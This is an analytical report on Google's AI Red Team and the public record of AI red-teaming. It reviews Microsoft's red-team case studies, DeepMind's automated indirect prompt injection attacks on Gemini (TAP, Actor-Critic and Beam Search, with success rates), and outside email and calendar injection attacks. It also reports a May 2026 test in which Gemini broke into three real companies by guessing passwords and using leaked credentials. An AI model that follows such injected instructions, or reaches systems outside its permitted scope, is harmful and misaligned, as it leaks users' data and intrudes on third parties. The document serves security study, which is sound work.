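An attacking agent also has to stay within the rules of engagement. In May 2026 Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI security, tested Gemini's hacking skills on a fictional company. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), the invented name matched a real internet domain, and Irregular had accidentally left some of the test environments connected to the internet. Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies, in one case by guessing passwords and in the others with login details it found online. Google said the model did no damage and stopped once it identified the companies as real. The AI Red Team is not known to have taken part, but its rule of attacking only Alphabet's systems also depends on knowing who owns a system. A red team that uses agents would be safer blocking their access to all other systems than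 relying on them to recognize which systems are off limits.

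## What the public record shows about the team's results

Google's strongest claims about the AI Red Team's results date from the summer when it first made the team public. Fabian and Crisp wrote that investing in AI expertise for staged attacks already looked "highly successful". They said exercises had exposed potential weaknesses and helped Google anticipate some of the attacks on AI systems that it was by then seeing. Fabian also told Help Net Security that Google does not launch a feature if it can't do so safely, however appealing the feature might be.

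Fabian and Crisp give no examples of attacks the team foresaw or changes Google made as a result. "Successful" is also ambiguous for a red team, because a long list of findings may mean that its members are skilled or that the products are weak. Fabian's remark about launches describes a policy, and he doesn't mention any feature the team stopped.

### The lessons of 2023

The lessons Fabian and Crisp drew are easier to check because they concern AI systems in general. One is that ordinary security controls greatly reduce the risk from many attacks. If few people can alter a model or its training data, few can plant a backdoor or poison the data. Prompt attacks and harmful content are harder to stop and may require several layers of protection, including checks on a model's inputs and outputs.

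Fabian and Crisp also warned that some findings have no simple fix, and prompt injection has turned out to be a clear example. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's GenAI security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, said it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that conventional computing has such problems too, including Spectre, a class of processor flaws. Engineers can't fully patch these flaws, so they block particular attacks and try to make the rest harder to carry out. It would therefore be unfair to judge a red team only by the share of its findings that the company has fixed.

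### The case for secrecy

Fabian and Crisp's report doesn't describe any real AI exercise or give a count of findings or repair times. Its examples are hypothetical, except the one on training data extraction, which comes from published research. Royal Hansen restated the lessons in his interview with Venables but did not describe an exercise either. When Help Net Security asked how the team works with AI experts, Fabian replied, "We can't speak to specific exercises", and described the fictional backdoor attack instead.

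Fabian did not explain the refusal, but there are good reasons for it. A detailed account of a successful attack could show other attackers how to repeat it, especially if the weakness has no simple fix. It could also reveal what the blue team failed to notice.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging the team's results. Public accounts don't show how many exercises it runs each year, how often the blue team detects it, or how long serious flaws stay open. Google could publish much of this as yearly totals without helping attackers much.

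Other companies' red teams also don't disclose all their methods, as *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) notes. The paper covers six exercises found through public reports and news stories, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and DeepMind's Gopher. None of the six was by Google's AI Red Team, but the selection was not meant to be complete.

### Microsoft's fuller account

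Microsoft has had an official AI red team since 2018 and has disclosed more about its work than Google has. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. It also shows how the balance between security and safety testing changed from year to year and describes five cases.

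In one case, the team found that an AI service for processing videos used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made file and possibly reach Microsoft's internal resources. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. The paper also describes an operation in which the team discovered the names of internal functions by writing prompts in a language for which models have little training data. The team then used hidden instructions to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

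The FFmpeg flaw had nothing to do with how AI models work, which fits Google's lesson about ordinary security. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple tricks often work as well as, and sometimes better than, attacks that calculate the most effective input from a model's internal mathematics.

Even this account has large gaps. Microsoft does not name the products in its case studies, say how many flaws the team found or report how long repairs took. Its totals also can't be used to judge Google's team, because Microsoft's red teamers do work that Google would classify differently. For example, they have played a distressed person seeking help from a chatbot and checked an image generator for gender bias by labeling 50 pictures per prompt. But the paper shows that a company can describe real attacks on its products without naming the targets.

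### DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

Google has published detailed results of attacks on its AI, but from a different team. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a malicious email or calendar event can make Gemini give away a user's secrets. In a typical test, the user has mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation and asks for a summary of the latest email. That email contains instructions to send the number to the attacker. The attack counts as a success only if Gemini calls the function that sends the number.

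For each scenario, the researchers created 2,000 artificial conversations, each with its own secret. They developed the malicious text on some of the conversations and tested it on others, because a real attacker would want one text that works on many people. They used three main automated methods to write it:

- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) has a model rewrite the text repeatedly and keeps the versions whose results come closest to the desired function call.
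- Actor-Critic has one model propose a text and another suggest improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to obey.
- Beam Search adds random fragments to a plain request and keeps those that make Gemini more likely to obey.

Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defenses, at least one method succeeded in over 70% of test conversations in every scenario. Producing a highly successful text cost less than $10. DeepMind then trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks paired with safe responses, and attacked it afresh. The success rates for stealing passport numbers were:

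| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average drop was about 47 percentage points, but TAP still succeeded almost every time in the calendar scenario. The training had covered the email function and left out the calendar one, to see whether the resistance would carry over.

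The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 with attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. In that test, which used other functions, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's security if they had stopped there. Their advice to adapt each attack to the defense also applies to a human red team that repeats old exercises.

Adding a warning after the untrusted text that told Gemini 2.5 not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. Such a warning could also stop Gemini from sharing information when the user wants it to, and the researchers suspect that it would work less well against attacks with several steps. They tested the models without the extra safeguards in Google's products, so the percentages don't show how likely an attack on a real user would be to work. Google has since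 replaced both models.

The AI Red Team does not appear to have taken part. All 14 authors worked at DeepMind, and neither their contributions list nor the acknowledgments section mentions the team. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the automated attacks in a blog post about its Security and Privacy Research team's work. The closest link is a paper in the bibliography on CaMeL, a defense that treats the model as an untrusted part of the system. The paper's authors include a "D. Fabian", presumably the head of Google's red teams.

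DeepMind's work was automated adversarial testing by Fabian and Crisp's definition, so it can't substitute for the AI Red Team's missing results. But it weakens the case for complete secrecy, because Google was willing to publish a 94.6% attack success rate against its own model.

### Flaws that outsiders found

Outside researchers have shown that similar attacks worked on Gemini products already in use. In an attack by Nassi, Cohen and Yair, someone sends the victim an email or calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the victim asks a Gemini assistant about their messages or schedule, the assistant reads the instructions and may follow them, for instance by switching on an appliance in the victim's home. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as a high or critical risk to users. They told Google, which introduced specific protections, and estimated that these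 could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

Google already knew of the general danger, because Rodriguez of DeepMind had described a similar attack on a user's calendar in 2023, but it had not prevented this attack.

In September 2025 the security company Tenable disclosed three more flaws, in Gemini's cloud assistant, search personalization and browsing tool. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes them as severe privacy risks that could have let an attacker steal private data. Google had fixed all three by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *'Gemini Trifecta' vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025).

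These cases suggest that "safely", in Fabian's remark about launches, can't mean free of serious flaws. They are weak evidence about the AI Red Team, because nobody outside Google knows whether the team had attacked these products. It may never have examined them, or it may have reported the same flaws and been waiting for fixes.

Google probably has the data for a better test, which is to count how often outsiders find attacks that its own teams missed. Gavish writes that Google records new prompt injection attacks in a single catalog, whether they come from human red teams, automated attacks, published reports or outsiders whom Google pays for finding flaws. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates and assign it to someone to fix. Gavish gives no count of the attacks that Google's teams missed, and he does not publish the results of the simulated attacks that he describes running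 with and without each new defense.

### The break-ins of May 2026

In May 2026, Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test by Irregular. The test was an evaluation of the model, not a red-team exercise against Google, and no source attributes it to the AI Red Team. In *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Kerns (2026) blames human error and reports that Gemini took no information from the systems it entered.

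Sabin (2026) reports in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* that the same faults at Irregular led to similar incidents with other labs' models. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Heather Adkins said that Google had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Irregular said it had fixed all known problems.

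Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. TechSpot, in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), accused the company of keeping quiet "for months". Irregular said that the laboratories learned of the incidents in late July, so Google may have been silent for closer to two months than four. Because Google confirmed the incidents only after a newspaper had found out, it is harder to draw conclusions from the absence of bad news about its other tests.

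### Whether AI red teams are disciplined enough

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has adopted too little of the discipline of security red teaming. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the AI papers described a preparatory stage to agree on goals and rules, or a scan of the target for weaknesses. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. Sinha and colleagues also criticize AI red teams for assuming unrealistic attackers, having poor procedures for disclosing flaws and using tools that are often little more than research code.

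Much of this doesn't apply to Google's AI Red Team, at least as Google describes it. The team imitates a chosen attacker under strict rules and often works with the security red team, which is close to what Sinha and colleagues recommend. Their complaint about disclosure is more relevant to Google. They say that researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data, and OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues suggest that better coordination might have prevented this. Fabian and Crisp had listed training data extraction among their six realistic attacks, but it is not known whether the AI Red Team tested those models.

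Some people in the field think AI differs too much from other software for this approach. They want separate centers for reporting AI flaws and separate reward programs, and they worry that adopting security's habits would give a fast-changing field the wrong structure. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether it goes through a model or ordinary software. That is a good answer for theft and fraud, but not for harm that happens without an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone seeks it deliberately.

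### Who decides what counts as harm

A second criticism is that testing run by companies leaves the public out of deciding what counts as harm. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. The researchers ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". At such events, people can try to make a finished system misbehave but have no direct influence on systems still in development. Singh and colleagues value the events as public education but want people's everyday experiences of harm to influence AI systems much earlier.

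Companies already involve some outsiders in testing. Google invites selected researchers to live hacking events where they test features before release, according to Gavish. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts, who may recognize harms that the company's own staff would overlook. But the researchers Google invites to test a nearly finished feature still have little say in whether Google should build it, or in which harms matter most.

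This criticism applies less to much of the AI Red Team's work, because almost everyone agrees that a stranger shouldn't be able to read their email or open their front door. Trust and Safety's testers have a harder task, since they must decide when speech becomes abuse. But the AI Red Team also makes a choice about harm whenever it picks an attacker and a goal, because a year spent protecting Google's models from theft leaves less time for testing attacks on the people who use them.
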